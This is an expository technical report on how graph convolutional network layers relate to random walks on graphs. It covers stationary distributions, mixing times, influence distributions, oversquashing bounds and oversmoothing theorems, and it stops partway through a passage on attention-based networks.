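# Random walks on graphs and the limits of graph neural network embeddings

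## Neighbourhood averaging as a random walk

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The nodes might be atoms in a molecule, members of a social network or papers in an archive. For each node, the network computes a list of numbers called the node embedding. Predictions about the node, such as the subject of a paper, depend only on this list, so two nodes with identical embeddings must get the same prediction. Much of the theory of these networks therefore concerns which differences between nodes, or between whole graphs, the embeddings preserve.

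For the graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used design, a good part of the answer comes from the older theory of random walks. Each GCN layer replaces a node's numbers with an average over the node and its neighbours. A random walk on the same graph moves at each step to a neighbour picked at random, and the same matrix describes both the averaging and a step of the walk. Theorems about walks can therefore become theorems about embeddings, including those on where walks settle and how fast, how often they return, and how long they take to reach a given node.

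### The GCN layer

A graph with n nodes has an adjacency matrix A, an n-by-n table with a 1 in position (i, j) if nodes i and j share an edge and a 0 otherwise. The degree d(i) of node i is the number of edges it has, which is the sum of row i of A. The feature matrix X has one row per node, containing that node's own data.

Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the GCN in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* and tested it mainly on citation networks. One of these, Cora, has 2,708 documents and 5,429 citation links, which they treated as undirected edges. Each document has a 1,433-entry feature vector recording the words in it. The task was to sort the documents into seven classes after training on only 20 labelled documents per class. The links help because papers tend to cite others on the same subject.

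A GCN layer averages each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. In the notation of Magner, Baranwal and Hero (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, lightly simplified, this is

H_new = σ(P H W).

Here H holds the current embeddings, one row per node, and starts out equal to X. The matrix P does the averaging. Training sets the weight matrix W, which mixes the features within each node and is the same for all nodes. The function σ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of k layers repeats the operation k times, with a new W each time. A common way to get a graph embedding, a single vector that describes the whole graph, is to average the final node embeddings.

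GCNs are message-passing networks, in which information crosses one edge per layer. Kipf and Welling used two layers on Cora, so the output for a document depends only on documents within two links of it.

In an ordinary graph a node is not its own neighbour, so averaging over neighbours would discard the node's own features. Kipf and Welling add a self-loop at every node, which changes A to A + I, where I is the identity matrix. Each self-loop adds 1 to its node's degree. Below, A and the degrees include self-loops wherever a graph has them.

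### Two readings of the same matrix

Let D be the diagonal matrix of degrees. The random-walk matrix P = D^(-1) A is the adjacency matrix A with each row i divided by d(i), the degree of node i. Entry P(i, j) is 1/d(i) if i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, so each row sums to 1.

Take a single feature, one number per node, and write it as a column x. The i-th entry of Px is the mean of x over the neighbours of i. But row i is also a list of probabilities, and P(i, j) is the chance that a walk at i steps to j. For two steps, P²(i, j) adds up P(i, l) P(l, j) over every possible intermediate node l, which gives the chance that a walk from i is at j after two steps. The same argument, repeated, covers any number of steps, and so

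(P^k x)(i) = Σ_j P^k(i, j) x(j) = the expected value of x at the end of a k-step walk from i.

After k rounds of averaging, the value at node i is the expected feature at the endpoint of a k-step random walk from i. The rest of the report builds on this identity. It is easy to confuse the direction of the walk, which runs outward from i, with the direction of the features, which travel inward to i.

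A real GCN also has weights and a nonlinearity, σ. Without σ, k layers compute P^k X W₁W₂…W_k, which separates the averaging from the learned weights, so the identity applies exactly to P^k X. This linear case has some practical relevance, since Magner and colleagues point to experiments in which removing the nonlinearity did not hurt accuracy on certain classification tasks. With the nonlinearity, a proof needs further assumptions about σ and the weights.

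### Three nodes worked by hand

Take the path a–b–c with a self-loop at each node. The degrees are 2, 3 and 2, and the rows of P are

- a: (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- b: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
- c: (0, 1/2, 1/2)

Let the feature be 1 at a and 0 elsewhere. Repeated averaging gives:

| Layers | a | b | c | a minus c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 5/18 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
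| 3 | 25/72 | 31/108 | 2/9 | 1/8 |
| limit | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 0 |

The eigenvectors of P explain the pattern. An eigenvector is a set of node values that averaging merely rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1, (1, 0, −1) has eigenvalue 1/2, and (3, −4, 3) has eigenvalue −1/6. Writing the starting feature as a mixture of the three gives the values after k layers in closed form:

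P^k x = (2/7)(1, 1, 1) + (1/2)(1/2)^k (1, 0, −1) + (1/14)(−1/6)^k (3, −4, 3).

Only the middle term differs between a and c, and it halves at every layer. After ten layers the gap between them is 1/1024. The gap never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic a classifier could still separate a from c at any depth. An argument that a deep network cannot tell two things apart must therefore assume finite precision or noise. Magner and colleagues do this explicitly by adding a small random error to each graph embedding.

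### Where the walk settles

The 2/7 in the table is the weight of node a in the walk's stationary distribution. A distribution π over the nodes is stationary if one more step leaves it unchanged, that is, if πP = π with π written as a row vector. On an undirected graph, π(i) is d(i) divided by the sum of all degrees. This is because if each node i starts with weight d(i), it sends weight 1 along each of its edges, so each node j receives d(j), the weight it started with. For the path with self-loops, π = (2/7, 3/7, 2/7).

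Lovász (1993) shows in the survey *Random Walks on Graphs* that, on a connected graph that is not bipartite, P^k(i, j) tends to π(j) as k grows, whatever the starting node i. So (P^k x)(i) tends to the same value for every node i, namely Σ_j π(j) x(j), the average of the original feature weighted by degree.

Bipartite graphs need separate care. A graph is bipartite if its nodes fall into two sides and every edge runs between the sides. The path a–b–c *without* self-loops is an example, with a and c on one side and b on the other. Averaging sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1/2, 0), then to (1/2, 0, 1/2), then back to (0, 1/2, 0), and so on for ever. The cause is an eigenvalue of −1, which flips sign at each step and never shrinks. Lecture notes from Boston University give the general rule: a connected graph has the eigenvalue −1 exactly when it is bipartite, and a disconnected graph has the eigenvalue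 1 more than once. Nothing else can stop a walk on an undirected graph from converging. (On a disconnected graph without bipartite pieces, each piece settles on its own average.)

The textbook remedy for bipartite graphs is the lazy walk, which stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes an ordinary step. Its matrix is (I + P)/2, which has no negative eigenvalues. The lazy walk has the same stationary distribution as the ordinary walk and, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, takes at most twice as long to converge.

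The self-loops of a GCN also make the walk aperiodic. In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, a survey of more than 200 architectures, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) note that a loop at every node rules out the bipartite case and with it the eigenvalue that prevents convergence. A lazy walk stays put with the same probability at every node, whereas a walk with self-loops stays put with probability 1/2 at a node with one neighbour and 1/100 at a node with 99. The loops also change the stationary distribution. On the three-node path, the plain and lazy walks both have π = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), while the walk with self-loops has π = (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). Theorems about lazy walks usually carry over to walks with self-loops, and vice versa, but the constants change.

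### The symmetric normalisation

The layer that Kipf and Welling actually proposed does not use P. It uses

S = D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2),

whose entry for an edge between i and j is 1/√(d(i)d(j)). They came to it from signal processing, by simplifying a family of filters on graphs. The simplification first gave them I + S, with S computed without self-loops. That matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so applying it layer after layer can make numbers explode or vanish. They replaced it with S computed *with* self-loops and called the change the renormalisation trick. In terms of walks, their first matrix was twice the symmetric form of the lazy walk, and the factor of two was what made repeated use unstable.

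Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, set this layer beside the plain-averaging one, which they credit to Hamilton and colleagues. The two matrices are close relatives, since P = D^(-1/2) S D^(1/2). They have the same eigenvalues, and multiplying an eigenvector of S by D^(-1/2) turns it into an eigenvector of P. Because S is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ can be chosen at right angles to one another with length 1. Lovász uses this to write the k-step probabilities as

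P^k(i, j) = π(j) + √(d(j)/d(i)) Σ_r λ_r^k v_r(i) v_r(j),

where the sum runs over every eigenvalue λ_r except the first, λ₁ = 1. If all of those are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the sum dies away and only π(j) remains, which proves the convergence claimed above.

So the two versions of the layer lose information at the same exponential rate, but their limits differ. Under P, all nodes end up with the same value. Under S, a feature x tends to a vector whose i-th entry is √d(i) times a constant, so the nodes' values become equal only after each is divided by the square root of the node's degree. On the three-node path with self-loops, (1, 0, 0) tends to about (0.286, 0.350, 0.286) under S, and node b remains distinguishable from the other two by its degree.

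### How many steps it takes

A limit at infinite depth would be of little interest if real networks never came near it. Let λ be the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than λ₁. From the formula for P^k, Lovász obtains

|P^k(i, j) − π(j)| ≤ √(d(j)/d(i)) λ^k.

The spectral gap is 1 − λ, and a larger gap means faster convergence. For the three-node path with self-loops, both λ and the gap are 1/2. Lovász uses the term for 1 − λ₂, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue when signs are counted. The two definitions agree unless the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, excluding 1, is negative.

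The mixing time expresses this as a number of steps. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The mixing time is the smallest k at which the walk's distribution is within a set distance ε of π, usually 1/4, from every starting node. On the path, a walk from a has distribution (1/2, 1/2, 0) after one step, at distance about 0.29 from π. After two steps the distribution is (5/12, 5/12, 1/6), at distance about 0.13. The distances for a walk from c are the same by symmetry, and a walk from b is closer to π at each step, so the mixing time for ε = 1/4 is 2.

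Writing γ for the gap and π_min for the smallest entry of π, a standard pair of bounds ties the two quantities together:

(1/γ − 1) ln(1/(2ε)) ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/γ) ln(1/(ε π_min)).

The mixing time depends heavily on the shape of the graph. If every node is joined to every other and to itself, each row of P is (1/n, …, 1/n), and a single layer gives all nodes the overall mean. A cycle of 100 nodes with self-loops has a gap of about 0.0013, so by the lower bound its mixing time is above 500. Expanders, which are sparse graphs with no bottlenecks, fall in between, and Lovász gives their mixing time as on the order of log n steps. A two-layer GCN on a long cycle is far from its limit, so theorems about the limit don't describe it. On a well-connected graph with thousands of nodes, a dozen layers may be enough for the limit to matter.

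### Features flatten, but the rows keep the degrees

Two limits follow from the convergence of P^k, and arguments about GCNs rely on both. The first is that the features P^k x tend to the same number at every node. This is the basic mechanism of oversmoothing, the loss of differences between node embeddings as layers are added.

Suppose the starting matrix is the identity, so that each node's feature vector has a 1 in the node's own position and zeros elsewhere. Kipf and Welling used this input for graphs without features in their timing experiments. With identity weights, the ReLU changes nothing because no entry is negative, and the embedding of node i after k layers is row i of P^k, which is the distribution of a k-step walk from i. The graph embedding is the average of those rows, which is the distribution of a walk from a uniformly random start, and it tends to π as k grows. On the three-node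 path it is (5/18, 4/9, 5/18) after one layer, already close to (2/7, 3/7, 2/7).

The limits are compatible because each column of P^k approaches a constant, which makes the nodes indistinguishable, but that constant depends on the degree of the column's node. A triangle with self-loops has π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so a very deep network with identity inputs can separate the path from the triangle by their graph embeddings, although it can no longer separate a from c within the path. However, the embedding needs as many entries as the graph has nodes, and the entries depend on how the nodes are numbered. Numbering b first changes the path's embedding from (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) to (3/7, 2/7, 2/7).

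A constant feature removes even this. Every row of P sums to 1, so averaging a column of ones returns a column of ones, on any graph without isolated nodes and at any depth. (An isolated node has no neighbours to average over, but a self-loop fixes that too.) Weights and nonlinearities do not help, because they apply the same function to the same numbers at every node. If a modeller with no node features uses a 1 for every node, a GCN built on P gives the same embedding to every node in the path, the triangle and the Cora citation network. Under S, one layer turns the ones on the path into about 0.91 at a and c and 1.15 at b, so the output retains some information about the degrees.

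## How one node's features influence another's embedding

We can use derivatives to extend the identity between averaging and random walks to a GCN with weights and a nonlinearity σ. In such a network, we can still compute how much the final embedding of node i changes when the input features of node j change slightly.

Xu and colleagues turned this into a definition. Write x_j for the input features of node j and h_i for the embedding of node i after k layers. The Jacobian ∂h_i/∂x_j is the table of all derivatives between the two, with one row per input coordinate and one column per output coordinate. The influence score I(i, j) is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dividing by the total over all nodes gives the influence distribution of node i,

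I_i(j) = I(i, j) / Σ_l I(i, l),

whose entries add up to 1.

For the linear network P^k X W₁…W_k, the Jacobian is P^k(i, j) times the product of the weight matrices. That product is the same for every j, so it cancels unless it is zero, and the influence distribution of node i is exactly row i of P^k. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025) prove in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* that, in linear networks that sum neighbours' features instead of averaging them, the influence of j on i is the share of all k-step walks from i that end at j. For node a on the path a–b–c with self-loops, two averaging layers give influences of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 from a, b and c. Two summing layers give 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, because two of the five two-step walks from a end at a, two at b and one at c.

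### The derivative as a sum over walks

The ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where it is negative, so for derivatives it works as a gate that is either open or shut. Take a two-layer GCN on the three-node path, with one feature per node and weights w₁ and w₂. By the chain rule, any influence on the final embedding of a must pass through the middle-layer value of a or of b:

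| Walk from a | Probability | Middle-layer gate on the way |
|---|---|---|
| a → a → a | 1/4 | a |
| a → a → b | 1/4 | a |
| a → b → a | 1/6 | b |
| a → b → b | 1/6 | b |
| a → b → c | 1/6 | b |

For any of the five walks to contribute, the gate of a in the last layer must also be open. The first step of a walk corresponds to the last layer because features travel in the opposite direction to the walk. If every gate is open, the derivatives with respect to the inputs at a, b and c are (5/12)w₁w₂, (5/12)w₁w₂ and (1/6)w₁w₂, as in the linear case.

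For k layers and several features per node, the derivative of output coordinate s of node i with respect to input coordinate r of node j is

Σ_walks [1/d(v₀)] [1/d(v₁)] … [1/d(v_(k−1))] · Σ_q Z_q w_q.

The outer sum runs over all k-step walks v₀, v₁, …, v_k from i to j, and the bracketed factors give the probability of each walk. The inner sum runs over routes q that start at coordinate r, end at coordinate s and pass through one coordinate in each layer between. The number w_q is the product of the k weights along the route, and Z_q is 1 if all the gates along it are open and 0 otherwise. Each gate is specific to a node and a coordinate, so Z_q varies from walk to walk and the inner sum does not factor out of the outer one.

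Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues gets round the problem with an assumption borrowed from earlier work on ordinary neural networks. It treats the gates as random and supposes that every path, meaning a walk together with a route, is active with the same probability ρ. Taking expectations replaces each Z_q by ρ. The inner sum becomes ρ times entry (r, s) of W₁…W_k, whatever the walk, and the walk probabilities add up to P^k(i, j). So

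E[∂h_i/∂x_j] = ρ P^k(i, j) W₁W₂…W_k.

Row i of P^k sums to 1, so normalising removes both ρ and the weights. This gives the theorem that, in expectation, the influence distribution of node i is the distribution of a k-step random walk starting at i.

Under the symmetric normalisation S, the same argument gives the influence of node j on node i as P^k(i, j)/√d(j), rescaled to sum to 1 over j. High-degree nodes therefore have less influence than the walk would give them. The influences on node a of the path become about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Networks that weight neighbours unequally correspond in the same way to biased walks.

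### What the equal-path assumption leaves out

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) makes the assumption more concrete by replacing each ReLU with a coin flip that lets its input through with probability γ, independently of everything else, so a path through k layers is active with probability γ^k. In a real network, the gates depend on the features. On the three-node path with w₁ = w₂ = 1, the inputs (1, 1, −3) shut b's middle-layer gate, and the influences on a are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The inputs (−1, −1, 3) shut a's middle-layer gate instead, and the influences are 1/3 each. An equal mixture of the two cases gives 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 again, though neither case alone matches the random walk. If training leads to weights that keep b's gate shut on most of the data, the average will not match the walk either.

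The definition of the influence score also takes absolute values, whereas the proof averages signed derivatives. The two agree if no weight is negative or if each node has only one feature in every layer, but they can otherwise differ. Suppose each node has one input feature and two middle-layer coordinates with weights 1 and −1, and the last layer adds the two coordinates. The product W₁W₂ is then zero, so the formula gives an expected derivative of zero between every pair of nodes, and these values cannot be normalised. But on positive inputs the first coordinate is always active and the second always inactive, so the true derivative is P²(i, j). The network's influence scores therefore match the random walk exactly, even though the proof does not apply to it.

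### Trained networks on Cora

Whether trained networks behave like the walk is therefore an empirical question. Xu and colleagues trained GCNs with two, four and six layers on Cora, computed the influence distributions of a few nodes from the definition, and drew them as heat maps beside the walk distributions from the same nodes. The maps look much alike. They differ mainly at nodes of very high degree, as expected, since the trained networks used S. This is decent evidence that the theorem is roughly right for ordinary GCNs on such data, but the comparison is by eye, with no numerical measure of fit.

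They also tried residual connections, which add a node's previous embedding to the output of each layer. A derivative can then pass through a layer without averaging, just as a walk can stay at a node for a step. The heat maps resembled those of a lazy walk with an extra 0.4 probability of staying put, a value they chose to match the heat maps. On the three-node path, two steps of that walk from a end at a, b and c with probabilities 0.55, 0.39 and 0.06, so c loses most of its influence. The walk slows by the same amount at every node, whether or not that node's embedding benefits from it.

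Extra layers widen the influence distribution only slowly on some graphs. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Finder, Shapira Weber and colleagues, 2025) shows that influence on a long path without self-loops follows the binomial distribution of a walk that steps left or right with equal chance. With 20 layers, a node can be influenced by nodes up to 20 steps away, but about 96% of the influence comes from within eight steps. The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of layers. Bianchi (2026) concludes in *Reachability is not enough* that doubling the range takes about four times as many rounds of averaging on graphs where walks spread this way.

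Expanders have the opposite problem. Their mixing time is only O(log n), so after that many layers every node has nearly the same influence on the embedding of every other, and the embedding carries little information about the node itself. Many real networks contain both kinds of region. In a Google Plus network that Xu and colleagues use as an example, a walk from the dense core soon covers almost the whole graph. A walk from the tree-like fringe stays among a small fraction of the nodes for about five steps, then reaches the core and suddenly spreads, so no single number of layers suits both starting points.

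### Jumping-knowledge networks

Xu and colleagues' remedy is the jumping-knowledge network, which passes the embeddings from all layers, not just the last, to a final step that combines them. They tested three ways of combining them. Concatenation places the embeddings side by side, and a later layer weights them in the same way for all nodes. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across the layers. LSTM attention uses a recurrent network to compute each layer's weight separately for each node. Under the same equal-path assumption, Xu and colleagues show that with max-pooling the influence of other nodes on i is a mixture of walk distributions of different lengths up to k, in proportions that depend on i's own features. Influence can therefore come mainly through short walks for a node in the core and through long walks for a node on the fringe.

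They compared the design with the GCN, with GraphSAGE, which samples a fixed number of neighbours, and with the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The tasks were to classify papers in the Citeseer and Cora citation networks, assign Reddit posts to communities, and predict protein functions. The last two tasks are scored by micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all classes into a number from 0 to 1.

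| Data | Baseline | Best jumping-knowledge result on that baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, accuracy | GCN, 2 layers: 77.3% | concatenation, 1 layer: 78.3% |
| Cora, accuracy | GCN, 2 layers: 88.2% | max-pooling, 6 layers: 89.6% |
| Reddit, micro-F1 | GraphSAGE: 0.950 | concatenation: 0.965 |
| Proteins, micro-F1 | GraphSAGE, 30 epochs: 0.690 | LSTM attention: 0.818 |
| Proteins, micro-F1 | GAT: 0.968 | LSTM attention, with links between all layers: 0.976 |

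The Cora result fits the theory best, because the plain GCN did best with two layers and the jumping-knowledge version with six. The gain of 1.4 points is about twice the standard deviation across the three random data splits. On Citeseer the gain is smaller than the GCN's standard deviation of 1.3 points. It also can't come from long walks, because the best network had one layer and so combined only a transformed copy of each node's features with a single round of averaging. The gain on proteins is large over GraphSAGE but nearly disappears over the much stronger GAT. The choice of combiner also matters, since LSTM attention did worse than the plain GCN on both citation networks (74.7% and 85.8%). The design helps in several cases, but these results are weak evidence that the walk analysis explains why.

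### An upper bound that needs no path assumption

Another approach is to bound each term in the sum over walks instead of averaging it. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues first did this in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (2021), for networks with one feature per node and for pairs of nodes whose distance equals the number of layers k. Only the shortest walks between such a pair have length k. If no layer can multiply a derivative by more than some constant C, the derivative is at most C^k S^k(i, j).

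They use the bound to explain oversquashing, with a binary tree as an example. A plain walk from the root has a chance of 1/2 · 3^(−r) of going straight down to a given node r + 1 levels below. For a node ten levels down, that is about 1 in 39,000. With self-loops the chance is lower still, 1/3 · 4^(−r), because the walk can also stay where it is. The root's embedding has to reflect exponentially many distant nodes, and each can change it only by an exponentially small amount.

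Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extend the bound to any number of features and to pairs at any distance. Their layer computes

h_i(new) = σ(α W′ h_i + β W″ Σ_u S(i, u) h_u),

where W′ and W″ are weight matrices, and the positive numbers α and β set how much the node's own embedding and its neighbours' embeddings count. (P or the plain adjacency matrix can take the place of S.) Let M = αI + βS. For a standard GCN, α is 0, β is 1 and M is just S. Their Theorem 3.2 states that after k layers, for every input coordinate r,

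Σ_s |∂h_i[s]/∂x_j[r]| ≤ (c w p)^k M^k(i, j).

Here c is the steepest slope of σ (1 for the ReLU), w is the largest absolute value of any entry in any weight matrix, and p is the width, the number of coordinates in each node's embedding. Summing over the p input coordinates as well shows that the influence score I(i, j) is at most p times the right-hand side.

The proof is by induction on the layers. With no layers, the embedding is the input, so the sum is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, which matches M⁰ = I. Now suppose the bound holds for all pairs of nodes after k layers, and write B(i, j) for its value. In the next layer σ multiplies derivatives by at most c, and each weight multiplies them by at most w. The derivative of each new coordinate is therefore at most

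c w [α B(i, j) + β Σ_u S(i, u) B(u, j)].

Multiplying by M produces the bracketed expression, and summing over the p output coordinates gives the factor p. Each layer therefore contributes one factor of c w p and one of M. The argument holds whichever gates are open, because a closed gate can only make a derivative smaller.

### The effect of width

The bound is the product of a factor that depends on the model, (c w p)^k, and one that depends on the graph, M^k(i, j). On a cycle of 20 nodes without self-loops, two shortest walks join opposite nodes i and j, so a standard GCN with ten layers has S^10(i, j) = 2^(−9), or about 0.002. If no weight exceeds 0.1 and the width is 8, then c w p = 0.8 and the bound is about 0.0002. However the network is trained within that limit, a node's features have almost no effect on the opposite node's embedding. With a width of 64 and the same limit on the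 weights, c w p = 6.4 and the bound is about 225,000, which is too large to be informative.

Di Giovanni and colleagues conclude that width can mitigate oversquashing. The theorem alone does not prove this, since raising an upper limit on influence need not raise the influence. A layer reaches the full factor of p only if its weights reinforce one another, for instance if they are all equal, and weights of mixed sign largely cancel. Their experiment is better evidence. One node held a label, a second node at a set distance had to output it, and all the others carried the same constant features. The GCN had one layer for each step between the two nodes. On all three graph families they tested, wider networks solved the task at larger distances.

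Making the network wider or its weights larger is a crude remedy, because it raises the limit for every pair of nodes at once. Nearby nodes still have far more influence than distant ones, and a network that is more sensitive everywhere may overfit. With the model held fixed, all four architectures tested did worst on a clique joined to a path, better on a plain ring, and best on a ring with extra cross-links. One of them, the GAT, falls outside the simple form of the bound because it weighs edges unequally. It also failed at long distances, though it seemed slightly more robust.

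### From proofs to particular networks

The walk theorem describes relative influence, so the influence distribution does not change if every derivative in a deep network shrinks by the same factor, even a million. The upper bound limits the absolute size of a derivative. A small bound proves that the embedding barely responds to the other node's features, but the actual influence can be small even when the bound is large. If no k-step walk joins i and j, both arguments give an influence of exactly zero for any weights.

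Later proofs differ in which of these losses they accept. Di Giovanni and colleagues return to the equal-path assumption to relate influence to commute times, while Magner and colleagues use a linear approximation of σ in their work on graphons.

For a particular trained network, one can compute the Jacobian directly, without either argument. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge et al., 2025) defines the range of a network at node i as the average distance from i to a node drawn from its influence distribution. For node a on the three-node path with all gates open, the range is 0 · 5/12 + 1 · 5/12 + 2 · 1/6 = 3/4. The calculation uses the trained weights and the actual gates, so it needs no assumption about paths. But Saber and Salehi-Abari point out that the full Jacobian takes memory proportional to the *square* of the number of nodes times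 the number of features. They instead use normalised walk counts, which one can compute before training but which describe the graph rather than the network.

Direct tests show how much the weights matter. Bianchi trained several architectures at distances of 2 to 10 to copy a label along a path that also held misleading labels. Four of them had a reach of 20 steps and were almost perfect at the training distances, but they fell to chance by distance 15. When Bianchi changed the label at the far end, their predictions no longer followed it reliably. A fifth, Stable-ChebNet, had the same reach and still scored 95% at distance 20. It dropped to chance at 21, where no walk was long enough to reach the label.

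Stable-ChebNet belongs to a family of networks that combine different powers of the graph matrix with positive and negative coefficients. Contributions from different walks can then cancel, and the result is no longer an average over walks. Bianchi shows that such filters can approximate a long-range average in a number of steps nearly proportional to its range, while plain averaging needs a number proportional to the square of the range. Repeated averaging with non-negative weights is therefore limited to a spread that grows as the square root of the number of steps, but this limit does not apply to message passing in general.

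## Why node embeddings converge as layers are added

Node embeddings in a deep GCN become more alike as layers are added, much as a random walk's position depends less on its starting node as the walk goes on. Li, Han and Wu (2018) reported that feature vectors became indistinguishable with added layers, and Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, credit them with naming this effect oversmoothing.

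Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Persistent Gaussian Perturbations Prevent Oversmoothing in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, also credits Li and colleagues with the first explanation, which treats a graph convolution as Laplacian smoothing. The Laplacian here is the matrix I − P. Applied to a feature x, it gives the difference between each node's value and the mean of its neighbours' values. Smoothing subtracts a fraction t of that difference:

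x_new = x − t(I − P)x.

With t = 1 this is Px, the averaging step of a GCN, and with t = 1/2 it is a step of the lazy walk.

### The linear case

As layers are added to a network without a nonlinearity, each feature approaches a constant on each connected component under P, because the random walk converges. Under S, each feature approaches a constant multiple of √d(i) on each component.

Let M be the set of embedding matrices that repeated multiplication by S can converge to. Within each component, every column of such a matrix is a multiple of √d(i). A node's row therefore depends only on its component and degree, so two nodes that share both have identical embeddings. One averaging step leaves the part of X in M unchanged and multiplies the length of the remaining part by at most λ, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of S other than 1. With self-loops, λ is below 1.

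The weights W do little to counter this, because they mix features within each node and so act the same way on every pattern across the nodes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, make this exact for linear networks built on P whose weight matrices are independent random draws from one distribution. They define μ as the sum of squared deviations of the node embeddings from their mean, divided by the sum of squares of the embeddings, and prove that μ^(1/(2k)) tends to λ with probability one for almost every input. In the long run, the deviations therefore shrink by a factor of λ per layer relative to the size of the embeddings. Apart from some mild conditions, the distribution of the weights does not affect this limit, because a long product of random matrices stretches almost every feature vector at the same rate,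 and the stretching cancels in the ratio.

### Oono and Suzuki's theorem

Oono and Suzuki extend the analysis to GCNs with the ReLU. Write dist(X) for the distance from X to the nearest matrix Y in M, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries of X − Y. Let s be the largest singular value of any weight matrix, which is the most that any of them can stretch a vector. Their theorem states that after k layers

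dist(X_k) ≤ (sλ)^k dist(X_0).

The proof bounds the distance to M after one layer. Averaging with S multiplies this distance by at most λ, as in the linear case. The weights multiply it by at most s, because YW is still in M and W stretches X − Y by a factor of at most s.

The remaining step is the ReLU, and *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (Zhang, Higham and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to see why it cannot increase the distance to M. On each component, a column of Y is some number c times the positive vector √d(i). The ReLU turns it into max(c, 0) times the same vector, so σ(Y) is still in M. The ReLU also never moves two numbers further apart, so σ(X) is at least as close to σ(Y) as X was to Y. The same reasoning covers the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. The argument fails if the limiting vector has entries of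 both signs, and Oono and Suzuki show in a two-node experiment that the distance can then increase.

The three-node path with self-loops has λ = 1/2, so the theorem guarantees convergence if s is below 2. Suppose the inputs are the identity matrix and every layer multiplies all features by the same number w, so that s = w. No entry is ever negative, and the ReLU changes nothing. After ten layers:

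| w | sλ | Distance from M | Size of the part in M | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 1/1024 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 6.2 | 1/1024 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 58 | 59,049 | 1/1024 |

For w = 3, the theorem's upper bound on the distance to M grows by 50% at every layer, and the actual distance grows at the same rate. The bound therefore can't show collapse, even though the embeddings are as close to M, relative to their size, as in the other two cases. For w = 0.8, the part of the embedding in M also shrinks, so the whole embedding tends to zero.

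### Large weights can keep nodes apart

When sλ is above 1, a network can also avoid collapse. Suppose node a of the path has features (1, 0), node b has (0, 0) and node c has (0, 1), and every weight matrix has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Averaging and multiplying by the weights gives (1, −1) at a, (0, 0) at b and (−1, 1) at c. The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which restores the original features, so the three nodes stay distinct at any depth. The largest singular value of each weight matrix is 4, so sλ = 2 and the example does not contradict the theorem. It does show that any theorem proving collapse for GCNs with the ReLU must restrict the weights or inputs.

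A small error can upset the balance in this example. If the first feature of a is 1.000001 instead of 1, the error has a small part in M, and that part doubles at every layer. After a little over 20 layers, it is about as large as the difference between a and c.

On real graphs, the theorem can be informative for only a very narrow range of weights. For Cora, Oono and Suzuki calculate that the threshold, 1/λ, is about 1.0036. Any s below 1 already makes the whole embedding shrink to zero, so the theorem adds something only for s between 1 and 1.0036. Oono and Suzuki widened this range by adding random edges to Cora, which raised the threshold to 1.11. On this noisy version, networks with s above the threshold did better than those below it in almost all configurations. Networks with s set to 10 also did better than networks with unconstrained weights. When a three-layer network was trained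 without constraints on its weights, s stayed above the threshold.

These results fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence that it explains why ordinary deep GCNs fail. Small weights can hurt a network for other reasons, and the freely trained network was outside the range the theorem covers. Accuracy also rose with the share of the output outside M (a correlation of 0.55), though Oono and Suzuki caution that s was also correlated with accuracy.

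Denser graphs mix faster and so have a higher threshold. Oono and Suzuki prove that on random graphs with N nodes, where each pair shares an edge with probability p, the theorem applies with probability at least 1 − ε if N is large enough and

s < (1/7) √((Np − p + 1) / ln(4N/ε)).

This limit grows without bound if the average degree grows faster than log N. But because of the constants, with 20,000 nodes and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side exceeds 1 only if the average degree is above about 665.

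### When attention changes the walk at every layer

The graph attention network (GAT) computes its averaging weights from the current embeddings. It gives each edge a score, then applies softmax, which turns the scores at a node into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer therefore still has a random-walk matrix P_t, but its transition probabilities depend on the layer and the input. These matrices generally have different eigenvectors and stationary distributions, so each matrix's eigenvalues do not determine how their product behaves.

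Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, prove that attention does not prevent collapse under these conditions:

- The graph is connected and either is not bipartite or has a self-loop at every node.
- The attention score is a continuous function of the embeddings.
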